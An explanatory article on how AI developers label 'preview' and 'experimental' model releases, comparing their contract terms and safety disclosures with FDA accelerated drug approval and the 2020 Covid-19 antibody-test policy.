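# Safety obligations for preview and experimental AI model releases

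## What a preview release is and what its label does

A preview release gives people outside an AI company access to a model that the company still calls unfinished. Developers use labels such as "preview", "experimental", "beta" and "early access", and no standard defines these terms. The label matters for safety because it may change what the developer must disclose about the model, how closely it must monitor the model in use, and when it must withdraw the model.

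### From internal use to general availability

A new model usually goes first to the developer's own staff, who use it while testing continues. The developer then brings in outside testers, such as security researchers or specialists in biology, who try to make the model misbehave. Sometimes a restricted release comes next, open only to named or vetted users. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide for "trusted access" programs, in which customers apply for models or capabilities that other customers cannot get. An open preview is available to anyone who signs up. The last stage is general availability, when the developer declares the model finished and offers it on its normal terms.

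The split between restricted and open previews is older than current AI products. Microsoft's terms for Azure Active Directory, a login service, distinguished a "private preview" for a few invited customers from a "public preview" for any customer with the right license. The public preview came with technical support but without the usual service guarantees.

Few models move through all the stages in order. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, a log of changes to Google's platform for AI developers, show that GLM 4.7, a Chinese model that Google hosts, went from "experimental" to general availability in 14 days in January 2026. Google put its own Gemini 3.1 Pro into preview on February 19, 2026, calling it its most advanced reasoning Gemini model, and Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* still list it as unfinished. The same terms list its predecessor,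 Gemini 3 Pro, but Google's developer documentation marks that preview as shut down, so the model seems to have been retired without ever leaving preview.

The developer also chooses the label. In the same month that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, it added two new Claude models from Anthropic to its platform, with no preview label in the log. There is no sign in the log that anyone had measured the models against a common standard of readiness.

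### What the label changes in the contract

The label most clearly affects the developer's contract with its customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, treat alpha, preview, early access and beta services as one class. OpenAI supplies these services "as-is", with no promise about their quality. It does not warrant that they will run without interruption, keep customers' content secure, or ever reach general availability. It also excludes them from its indemnities, which would otherwise cover certain third-party claims against a customer, such as copyright claims.

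Under its services agreement, OpenAI normally lets business customers terminate after an update that materially reduces what the service can do, but not if the update is to a beta feature. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from OpenAI's Business Terms of January 1, 2026 that rules out any liability for beta services.

Other large providers have similar terms. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2021) exclude previews from its service-level agreements, the uptime guarantees that paying customers normally get. Google Cloud kept this exclusion when it amended the preview clauses on May 29, 2026. Microsoft publishes separate supplemental terms for previews on Azure, its cloud platform, and last updated them in November 2026.

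| Provider | Labels covered | Live business use | Liability to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alpha, preview, early access, beta | No express ban; offered for testing and evaluation | None, under the January 2026 Business Terms |
| Anthropic | Pre-release, beta, preview or similar | "May not be suitable" | $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less |
| Google Cloud | Early access, alpha, beta, preview, experimental | Banned for generative AI previews, with many exceptions | $25,000 or the main agreement's limit, whichever is less |
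| Microsoft | Preview, beta, other pre-release | Not intended for generative AI; banned for early-access previews | Left to the main Azure agreement |

Anthropic's liability cap is zero for a customer who has paid nothing. Google's is higher, but still small compared with what a business could lose if it built a faulty model into its product.

The limits on "production" use, meaning use in a live product or business process, have broad exceptions. Google Cloud restricts generative AI previews to evaluation and testing, and forbids customers to show the output to third parties. On its main AI developer platform, it lifts both restrictions for many models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also lifts them there for all paid generative AI previews, so the restrictions end at about the point where a preview becomes a commercial product.

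Google's documentation for individual developers has moved the same way. In an earlier version, Google described its experimental models as "not for production use" while opening them to all users. In the newer version, it defines a preview as a model that "may be used for production" and will typically have billing enabled. Anthropic has also softened its wording, from telling customers that beta services "are not suitable" for production to saying in its current terms that they "may not be". Microsoft is stricter with its early-access previews, which include anything it labels "frontier", "research" or "experimental". Customers may test these only internally and must keep their use confidential.

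The other large difference is that Google reserves the right to change, suspend or discontinue a preview at any time without notice. In practice it has often given about a month. Google Cloud told customers on March 3, 2026 to stop using a group of preview video models by April 2. It gave customers 98 days when it retired a group of finished image models later that month. The right to withdraw a preview without notice is potentially the most useful term in the contract for safety, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault can withdraw the model at once without breaching any promise to its customers. But the clause does not oblige Google to use this right when a fault appears, and in its notices of early 2026 Google directed customers to replacement models without mentioning safety.

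### What the label leaves unchanged

Calling a model a preview does not make it weaker or safer, and the label does not reliably show whether the model has changed. When Google moved its Gemini 2.5 models from "experimental" to "preview" in its consumer app in May 2025, it told the technology news site 9to5Google (2025) that these were "just name changes". Google Cloud recorded at least three updates between September and December 2025 to Google's virtual try-on model, which shows shoppers how clothes would look on them, but the model kept the same preview name throughout.

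The label also does little to limit how many people use a model. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview", free to anyone with an account. The announcement asked for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers and would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. Five days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported more than a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI started selling a subscription in February, and the words "Free Research Preview" were still at the bottom of the chat page that summer.

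OpenAI's warnings accurately described the kinds of fault to expect. But the label "research preview" suggests a study with a limited number of participants, and by early 2023 ChatGPT was a mass-market product.

A contract also cannot settle what happens to people who never agreed to it. If someone uses a preview model to write a convincing scam, the victim has not accepted any "as-is" clause. The four providers' preview clauses mostly divide commercial risk between seller and buyer. They do not commit the developer to run particular safety tests, report incidents, or finish its evaluation by a given date.

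Microsoft comes closest to treating the label as a safety matter. It warns that preview models on its AI platform may be more likely to produce harmful content and easier to "jailbreak", or trick past their safeguards. It makes customers responsible for reading the documentation and adding suitable protections. Microsoft discloses more than the other three do about previews as a class, but it leaves much of the safety work to customers, who know less about a model than its developer does.

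Some monitoring terms apply whether or not a model is labelled a preview. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to retain and review what customers send to "Covered Models", a class it designates itself, even where it had agreed to modified retention terms such as zero data retention.

### Safety reports

Much of what outsiders can learn about a model's risks comes from its safety report, in which the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually call this report a model card or a system card. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index page for its reports, describes them as structured overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated". Google's guidance for developers notes that the industry has no single template. The guidance also recommends telling users plainly when a technology is experimental and may behave in unexpected ways.

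A developer can publish a report on time even when a model is labelled a preview. Google DeepMind dates its cards for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to the day each model entered preview on Google's cloud platform. However, the index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote stating that Google released it "as an experimental model only". The wording suggests that the experimental label is enough to justify the missing card.

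### Why developers release previews, and the worry about them

Developers' main argument for previews is that some faults appear only in real use. Google has explained that it releases experimental models to gather feedback, and that what it learns shapes wider releases. (It gave two other reasons as well: getting updates to developers quickly, and highlighting "the pace of innovation" at the company.)

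The argument about faults is sound because testing can easily miss rare ones. If a fault turns up once in every million conversations, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. The team would need about three million for a 95% chance. Real users also do things that testers would not think of, such as pasting in strange documents, connecting the model to other software, and retrying until a safeguard fails.

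However, the same arithmetic also limits the argument. After 100 million conversations, about 100 people will have encountered the fault, and the developer could have learned most of what it needed from the first few. A preview with a few million conversations would probably have found the fault while exposing far fewer people to it. Even this assumes, optimistically, that users recognize a fault and report it. Someone who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out. Wide exposure therefore produces evidence only if the developer is looking for it, and a preview without serious monitoring has the risks of early release without much of the benefit that justifies them.

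Preview labels are a concern because they can let a developer postpone safety work when many people are already using the model. The developer alone decides when to remove the label, so if the safety report or the last round of tests is due at general availability, the developer can delay it by keeping the label. Some previews, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, never reach general availability, so work due at that stage is never required, however many people used the model.

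A preview label's warning is easy to add and may make some users more careful. A developer could argue that, realistically, it would otherwise release the same model on the same day without the warning. This supports including the warning, but it is a poor argument for delaying the safety report or monitoring the model less, because the same people are exposed whether or not the release is called a preview.

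### Three questions for comparing cases

Regulators of medicines, pesticides and aircraft faced this problem long before AI companies did. Some of them grant a provisional authorization: permission to supply a product before the evidence normally required is complete, on condition that more follows. The details differ a great deal between industries, but the same three questions can be put to each arrangement, and to an AI preview:

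- What did the supplier have to show before supply began? This is the evidence threshold.
- What did the supplier tell users about the evidence that was still missing?
- What did the supplier owe after supply began? These post-market duties can include monitoring, reporting incidents and finishing a study.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, no regulator had set a threshold for the evidence it needed before release. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT was a "research preview" and gave them a brief list of its limitations. It promised to learn from their feedback but had no deadline, and no AI-specific law in the United States required it to report what it found.

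## Drugs approved early on indirect evidence in the United States

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before trials have shown that it helps patients feel better or live longer. The company must first show that the drug changes something, such as the size of a tumor, that probably predicts such a benefit. It must then run a further trial to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA decides when an approval is provisional and when it stops being so, whereas an AI developer chooses its own preview label.

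The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). About half of these became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. The procedure therefore provides three decades of evidence on whether suppliers keep their promises after an early release.

### How the procedure works

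The FDA introduced accelerated approval in December 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. American law already required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, and people with HIV were dying while those trials ran. According to *The Need for the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2022), a factsheet from the biotechnology trade association BIO, these patients drove the change because they would accept some uncertainty for earlier treatment. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers only drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses that offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. Accelerated approval is separate from emergency authorization, which the FDA used for Covid-19 products.

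To meet the evidence threshold, a company usually shows that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. Tumor shrinkage is a common example. Doctors can see on a scan within months whether a tumor has shrunk, but showing that people live longer can take years and many more patients. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

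A surrogate can mislead even when it tracks the disease closely. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, gives the example of a drug that lowers an infected patient's fever but may do nothing to the infection itself. The FDA also cites drugs that raised "good" cholesterol but did not bring the expected benefits for the heart. However, the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as evidence for ordinary approval, with no confirmatory trial required, because many trials of many drugs have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes.

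The legal standard is otherwise the same as for any other drug. The company still needs substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug affects the surrogate, and enough safety data to judge the risks. In theory, this leaves only the link between the surrogate and the benefit unconfirmed. But the trials also tend to be smaller or shorter than usual, so the FDA acknowledges that it may know less about rare or delayed side effects.

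"Reasonably likely" also leaves much room for judgment. Exondys 51, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is meant to restore dystrophin, a protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought that patients would need at least 10% of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. But the FDA approved the drug in 2016 based on levels below 1% of normal, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount. Its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, missed the deadline for the confirmatory evidence and still sells the drug.

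The company must briefly describe any uncertainty about the drug's benefit in the drug's label, which is the official prescribing information. This description goes in the section on what the drug is for, and it usually names the surrogate and warns that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial. The FDA can also require the company to submit its advertising at least 30 days before using it.

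This warning is much more specific than "preview" or "experimental", but it often doesn't reach patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from insurers, drug companies, patient groups and other bodies. They report that doctors often know little about a drug's approval status, or do not tell patients that trials are still checking whether it works.

The company must then run a confirmatory trial, which normally measures the benefit directly. Recruiting patients is hard once the drug is on sale, because those who can get it on prescription have little reason to risk being given a placebo. Folotyn, a treatment for a rare lymphoma, received accelerated approval in 2009. Fourteen years later, its confirmatory trials were still unfinished, and the FDA concluded that this was mainly because they had not been under way when it approved the drug. A new trial is now planned to finish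 in 2030.

If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA releases the company from the requirement and the drug has ordinary approval, a step called conversion. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA may withdraw the approval but doesn't have to. Accelerated approvals have no expiry date, unlike Japan's conditional approvals for cell therapies, so a drug with a late or failed trial stays on the market until the FDA or the company withdraws it.

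### How often the promised evidence arrived for cancer drugs

Most recent accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) used public FDA data to track these approvals. They found 129 from 2013 to 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a type of cancer separately. For the 46 granted by the end of 2017, which gave companies more than five years to finish their trials, they checked whether a confirmatory trial had shown longer survival or better quality of life.

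Of the 46 drugs, 20 (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Another 19 showed no such benefit, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, including at least nine that had not been shown to provide this benefit.

This is because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Liu and colleagues found that only 19 of the 48 conversions in the wider group were based on overall survival. Another 21 were based on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse, and seven on tumor response. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. A cancer drug can thus go from first approval to full approval on indirect evidence alone.

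Some of these decisions have a reasonable defense. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which is kinder to the patients but shrinks the measured difference in survival. A larger or longer trial might also find a benefit that the confirmatory trial missed. But a statistically significant gain can be too small to matter to patients, so 43% may also be too high. The figure is best read as the share of approvals for which direct evidence of benefit had arrived, which is low for drugs that had been on sale for at least five years.

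Converting a drug from accelerated to regular approval on weak evidence also makes later problems harder to fix. In *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a release from the American Association for Cancer Research, Edward Cliff points out that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts a drug, which makes it harder to get further trials finished on time or to take the drug off the market.

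Over the study period, the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the typical time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. An analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite found instead that the average time to conversion fell, from 4.3 years before 2014 to 2.3 years since. The two analyses cover different periods, and averages for recent approvals can be misleadingly short because the slowest ones have not converted yet.

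### Makena: four years on sale after a failed trial

Makena was an injection for pregnant women at risk of giving birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in 2011 because an earlier trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. Premature babies are more likely to be ill or to die, so it seemed reasonably likely that the drug would make babies healthier. The manufacturer had to run a larger trial to check.

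That trial, reported in 2019, found no improvement in the babies' health and did not reproduce the reduction in premature births. The doubt at approval had been whether fewer premature births would mean healthier babies, but the drug's effect on premature births turned out to be unreliable too.

The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the process took 30 months, ending in April 2023. Doctors could prescribe the drug for about eight years before the missing evidence arrived, and for almost four more after it proved unfavorable.

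Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that companies have formally contested only three such proposals. The first concerned Avastin, a cancer drug that the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008. After four confirmatory trials failed, the FDA announced in late 2010 that it would seek to withdraw that approval, and the process took 11 months. Many of those interviewed think the system worked in this case. The comparison suggests that the risk taken in approving Makena was less of a problem than the lack of a quick way to withdraw it.

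### Aduhelm: approval after the direct evidence fell short

Aduhelm, made by Biogen, clears deposits called amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen applied for ordinary approval based on large trials that measured memory and thinking, but the FDA's outside advisers voted against approval. In June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval, using plaque removal as the surrogate.

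Accelerated approval exists for cases in which direct evidence would take too long to collect, but here the direct evidence already existed and the advisers had found it inadequate. Three of them resigned, and congressional investigators raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval as a workaround.

The surrogate was also weak. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, companies have put eight plaque-clearing antibodies through late-stage trials. The drugs cleared plaque effectively, but only two, donanemab and lecanemab, showed any sign of slowing mental decline. Those two results give some support to the theory behind the surrogate, but they are a poor basis for assuming that the next drug to clear plaque will help patients.

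The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to deliver the results of a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm, which was initially priced at $56,000 per patient per year. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, in effect set a stricter condition than the FDA. It announced that it would cover Aduhelm and similar drugs only under a scheme that ties payment to the collection of further evidence.

Biogen discontinued Aduhelm in 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial, so it never produced the evidence it owed. Its duty to finish the trial lasted only as long as it wanted to keep selling the drug. This leaves a gap, because people who took the drug still have an interest in knowing what it did to them. The same gap exists when a developer retires an AI preview before calling it finished.

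### The 2022 reform

In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those drugs had trials past their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were late.

Congress changed the law in December 2022, after thirty years of slow confirmatory trials. The most important change lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and refuse approval if one is not. In the preamble to its original 1992 rule, the FDA had written only that it expected the studies would usually be under way at approval.

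The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) counts a trial as under way if its completion date is realistic, progress so far gives enough assurance that the company will meet that date, and the first patients have enrolled. Where the FDA expects recruitment to become especially hard once the drug is on sale, it may require the company to finish enrolling before approval. The draft allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that cannot start until a future event, such as an outbreak.

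Congress also made the duties after approval more specific. By the date of approval, the FDA must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date. The U.S. Code now requires the company to report its progress within 180 days of approval and at least every 180 days after that, instead of once a year. The FDA must publish what the company reports, so that doctors, insurers and investors can also see when a trial falls behind.

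Finally, the law gives the FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug. The agency can use it when a company fails to pursue its trial diligently, when the trial fails, when other evidence shows that the drug's safety or effectiveness has not been established, or when the company's advertising is false or misleading. The company still gets notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and the manufacturer appealed. Withdrawal took seven months, less than a quarter of the time it took for Makena.

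*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed confirmatory trials for cancer drugs faster when they had started them before accelerated approval. This finding doesn't prove that the early start caused the difference, since a well-organized company may be quicker at every stage. But an early start could plausibly have this effect, because it is difficult to recruit patients after approval.

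### How the FDA has used its new powers

The FDA has become more willing to withdraw accelerated approvals for cancer uses. It withdrew six between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking the company to do it voluntarily. The increase started before the 2022 law, so the law cannot be the only cause.

The agency has also turned applications away. In March 2024 it rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab over enrollment in its confirmatory trials. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* quotes a Regeneron executive who complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant, and the draft guidance of January 2025 was partly a response to that complaint. *Merck, Daiichi pull lung cancer filing after FDA pushback deals another blow* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer treatment in September 2026, after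 the FDA told them that their data fell short of what accelerated approval required. The FDA still uses the procedure, however, and earlier that month it granted a new approval for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026).

The FDA has made at least one exception to the rule that confirmatory trials must already be under way. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The manufacturer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could not easily start the trial first. The FDA let it begin enrolling patients in early 2026. With so few patients and so little money, strict enforcement might have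 left patients without the drug, but trials in these conditions are also the most likely to run late.

A drug can still stay on the market after its confirmatory trial fails. Ocaliva, a liver drug with accelerated approval since 2016, failed its trial, and the FDA's advisers voted in 2024 that the results did not support full approval. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, even though some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The agency did not ask the manufacturer to withdraw the drug until 2025, after finding further safety concerns, and the manufacturer complied. The FDA had a reason to wait, because a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial had looked favorable, but patients meanwhile kept taking a drug with known risks and no confirmed benefit.

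The 2022 powers also cover only accelerated approvals, although the FDA orders studies after many ordinary approvals too. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 over the objections of some of its own experts, who thought the safety data too limited, and ordered a 300-patient study of its safety risks, including liver damage. By the fall of 2025 only 21 patients had enrolled. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably caused by the drug. In April 2026 it published a proposal to withdraw the approval.

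### Elevidys: a safety problem after conversion

Elevidys, another Sarepta product, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that costs $3.2 million per patient. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, children on Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo improved by 1.9, a difference too small to rule out chance.

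The trial had failed on its main measure. The FDA nevertheless converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk, and granted a new accelerated approval for those who could not. It relied on secondary measures, such as how quickly a child could stand up. Parents and patient groups considered these measures meaningful, and they may well be right that such abilities matter more to a child than a composite score. But Sarepta had not designed the trial to produce reliable results on the secondary measures, and when a trial has many of them, some will usually look good by chance.

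Then several patients died of acute liver failure. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, without going through the formal steps for withdrawal. Parents and patients protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticize the FDA's handling of this because the sudden halt gave families no chance to be heard or to prepare. The criticism is fair, but the formal procedure would have been too slow. Even the faster version took seven months for Pepaxto, which is a long time to keep giving a treatment that may be killing people. A regulator needs a way to pause supply within days while it investigates, and a separate, slower process for deciding whether the product should come back.

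The case also shows why monitoring for harm cannot wait for the confirmatory trial. Surrogate endpoints predict benefits but give no information about risks. Serious side effects often appear before anyone knows whether the drug works, particularly when its benefit is modest. During a trial, an independent board reviews interim results and can recommend stopping, but no such board monitors patients who get the same drug on prescription.

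### The case for early access

Waiting for complete evidence also causes deaths, which is the main argument for accelerated approval. It brought HIV drugs to people who would otherwise have died before the trials ended. It also gave early access to Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukemia, and to Keytruda, which has greatly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma. Merck, which makes Keytruda, estimates that patients got it about three years sooner than under ordinary approval.

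*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to weigh these gains. It covers 90 accelerated approvals for cancer granted between 2012 and 2020, and estimates what Medicare patients gained from having the drugs before the FDA converted the approvals to regular ones or withdrew them. About 179,000 people received a drug early and together gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion.

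The average hides a very uneven distribution. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Forty-one produced none, and four appear to have shortened lives. About 17% of the patients received a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew, and by 2020 the share had risen to about a quarter. (The estimates rely on a model, and the researchers assumed no gain where survival data were missing, so the true total could be somewhat higher.)

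Supporters of accelerated approval can accept all of this. If nobody can tell in advance which three drugs will succeed, the FDA has to approve many disappointing ones to get those three early. Requiring stronger evidence for every drug would also have delayed the melanoma and lung cancer treatments, and patients would have died waiting. Many people with advanced cancer would knowingly take a drug that might not work, although others want more certainty before they accept the side effects.

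However, the FDA has some information to guide the choice. The people whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed saw a large effect on the surrogate as a good sign and a small one as a bad sign, so the FDA could turn away the weakest candidates, such as Exondys 51, with little effect on the strongest.

The argument also justifies early access only while the answer is really unknown. Among the breast cancer drugs that Naci and colleagues studied, those that lengthened survival spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval before the FDA settled their status, compared with 36 months for those that did not. When the researchers limited early access in their model to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of each year of life gained fell from $263,000 to $179,000.

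## Covid-19 antibody tests sold on a disclaimer in 2020

In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests before it had reviewed any evidence that they worked. Each company had to check its own test, notify the FDA, and include a notice that the FDA had not reviewed it. This policy was much closer to an AI preview than accelerated approval is, because the sellers did their own testing and a warning replaced outside review. Under accelerated approval, FDA staff examine a drug's evidence before anyone can buy it. The FDA reversed the antibody-test policy after seven weeks.

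### How emergency use authorization works

The policy was an exception to a procedure that was already fast. Since 2004 the FDA has been able to grant emergency use authorization, which lets a company supply an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. HHS OIG's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the federal health department's inspector general, sets out the four criteria:

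- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe, on the available evidence, that the product "may be effective".
- It is reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The standard for emergency authorization, "may be effective", is well below the usual standard for a medical device, which is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. An application for emergency authorization of a test is 100 or 200 pages long, compared with about 2,000 for full approval, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), an audit for Congress. But FDA staff still review the data before they authorize a product. In March 2020 they took an average of three days to decide on a Covid-19 test.

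Authorization also comes with conditions. The maker of a test must give health workers fact sheets on how to use the test and interpret its results. It must also collect data on the test's performance, report suspected false results, and get the FDA's permission before changing the test. The authorization ends when the emergency declaration does, but the FDA can revoke it sooner if the test no longer meets the criteria or if revoking it is otherwise necessary to protect public health.

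### The March 2020 policy

The FDA relaxed this procedure because the United States had far too few tests. On February 4, 2020, it authorized a diagnostic test, which detects a current infection, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many public laboratories could not get the test to work because the CDC had contaminated a component during manufacturing. The FDA authorized no other test until February 29. That day, it also said that qualified laboratories could start using their own diagnostic tests as long as they applied for authorization within 15 business days. It made a similar offer to commercial makers of these tests on March 16.

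The FDA set looser terms for antibody tests on the same day. These tests detect antibodies the body makes in response to the virus, so they can show that someone has had Covid-19 but cannot diagnose a current infection. Their makers had to validate them and notify the FDA, but never had to apply for authorization. Test reports had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the result could not diagnose or rule out infection. The FDA also meant to limit the tests to laboratories certified for complex work.

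The FDA had sensible reasons for this. Shah and Shuren, two senior FDA officials, explain in their post *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that researchers needed the tests to estimate how far the virus had spread and to learn whether past infection gave immunity. Because the tests were not meant for diagnosis, the FDA thought it could be more flexible about them. Expert laboratories could also check a test before relying on it, and several did. The agency had few reviewers to spare and wanted them to work on diagnostic tests.

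### What came onto the market

Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, Fierce Biotech reports, and by the end of April 164 had done so. The FDA authorized its first antibody test on April 1 and had authorized only 12 by May 4.

Politicians helped create demand for antibody tests. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, counted 45 mentions of antibody testing in White House briefings on the pandemic. On March 31, 113 members of Congress called for rapid deployment of the tests so that people could prove their immunity and leave home. At the time, nobody knew whether antibodies protected people from catching the virus again, or for how long. Insurers also had to pay for the tests, even for uses the FDA had ruled out (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance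 missteps*).

By contrast, few commercial makers of diagnostic tests took up the FDA's offer to sell before review. One told HHS OIG that insurers would not pay for its test until it had authorization, which also brought protection from some lawsuits. Makers of diagnostic tests generally sold their own products, while some antibody-test companies resold other manufacturers' tests, mostly from abroad.

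Some sellers contradicted the disclaimer. Bodysphere falsely announced that its test had emergency authorization, and news outlets reported the test as a breakthrough before the FDA denied the claim. Other companies claimed FDA approval, or advertised their tests for diagnosis or home use. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that 97% of people without antibodies would test negative. The true figure was close to 20%, according to West and colleagues.

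The FDA added to the confusion by listing on its website the tests whose makers had notified it. West and colleagues argue that this made unvalidated tests seem legitimate. Even buyers who read the disclaimer learned only that the FDA had not checked the test, not how often it was wrong.

### Why small error rates mattered

A test that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the people who test positive. Suppose that 5% of a population has had the virus, and that a test detects 90% of people who have antibodies (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result to 95% of people who don't (its specificity). Out of 10,000 people, 500 have had the virus, and the test correctly identifies 450 of them. Of the 9,500 who have not, 5%, or 475 people, also test positive, so more than half of the positive results are false.

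CDC (2020) used the same figures in its advice to doctors that May and put the chance that a positive result was correct at 49%. That chance depends heavily on the test's specificity and on how common past infection is. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% throughout.

| Share previously infected | Specificity | True positives per 10,000 people | False positives per 10,000 people | Chance that a positive is correct |
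|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 5% | 95% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 450 | 48 | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A positive result that is right 49% of the time is nearly useless to someone deciding whether to visit an elderly parent, and a false positive could be dangerous if it makes the person less careful. CDC suggested giving everyone who tested positive a second, different test. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 405 true positives and 24 false ones remain, so a positive is right about 95% of the time. But the two tests together miss 95 of the 500 people who had the virus, while one test alone misses 50.

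The original test would still have been good enough for research. In a survey, 9.25% of people would test positive, and a researcher who knew the test's two error rates could calculate the true infection rate of 5%. But if the maker had wrongly claimed a specificity of 99%, the researcher would have estimated that about 9.3% had been infected, nearly twice the true share. The lack of review therefore also undermined the research that the FDA had opened the market to support.

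### The reversal in May

In April the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a federal research body, to evaluate antibody tests in its own laboratories. The institute ran each test on 30 blood samples that contained antibodies and 80 that did not. Eight of the first 11 tests fell short of the FDA's requirements, according to The Dark Report's *Serology Test Review* (2020), a trade newsletter article. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorization requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

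These results may make the whole market look worse than it was, because the institute evaluated some tests that the FDA already wanted more data on. The panels were also small. If a test detected 27 of 30 positive samples, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. West and colleagues recommend using at least 100 samples of each kind.

On May 4 the FDA told commercial makers to apply for authorization within 10 business days or stop distributing their tests. Companies that applied could keep selling while they waited for a decision. The FDA also required at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A test that barely met these minimums, like the one in the worked example, would still give more false positives than true ones where only 5% of people had been infected.

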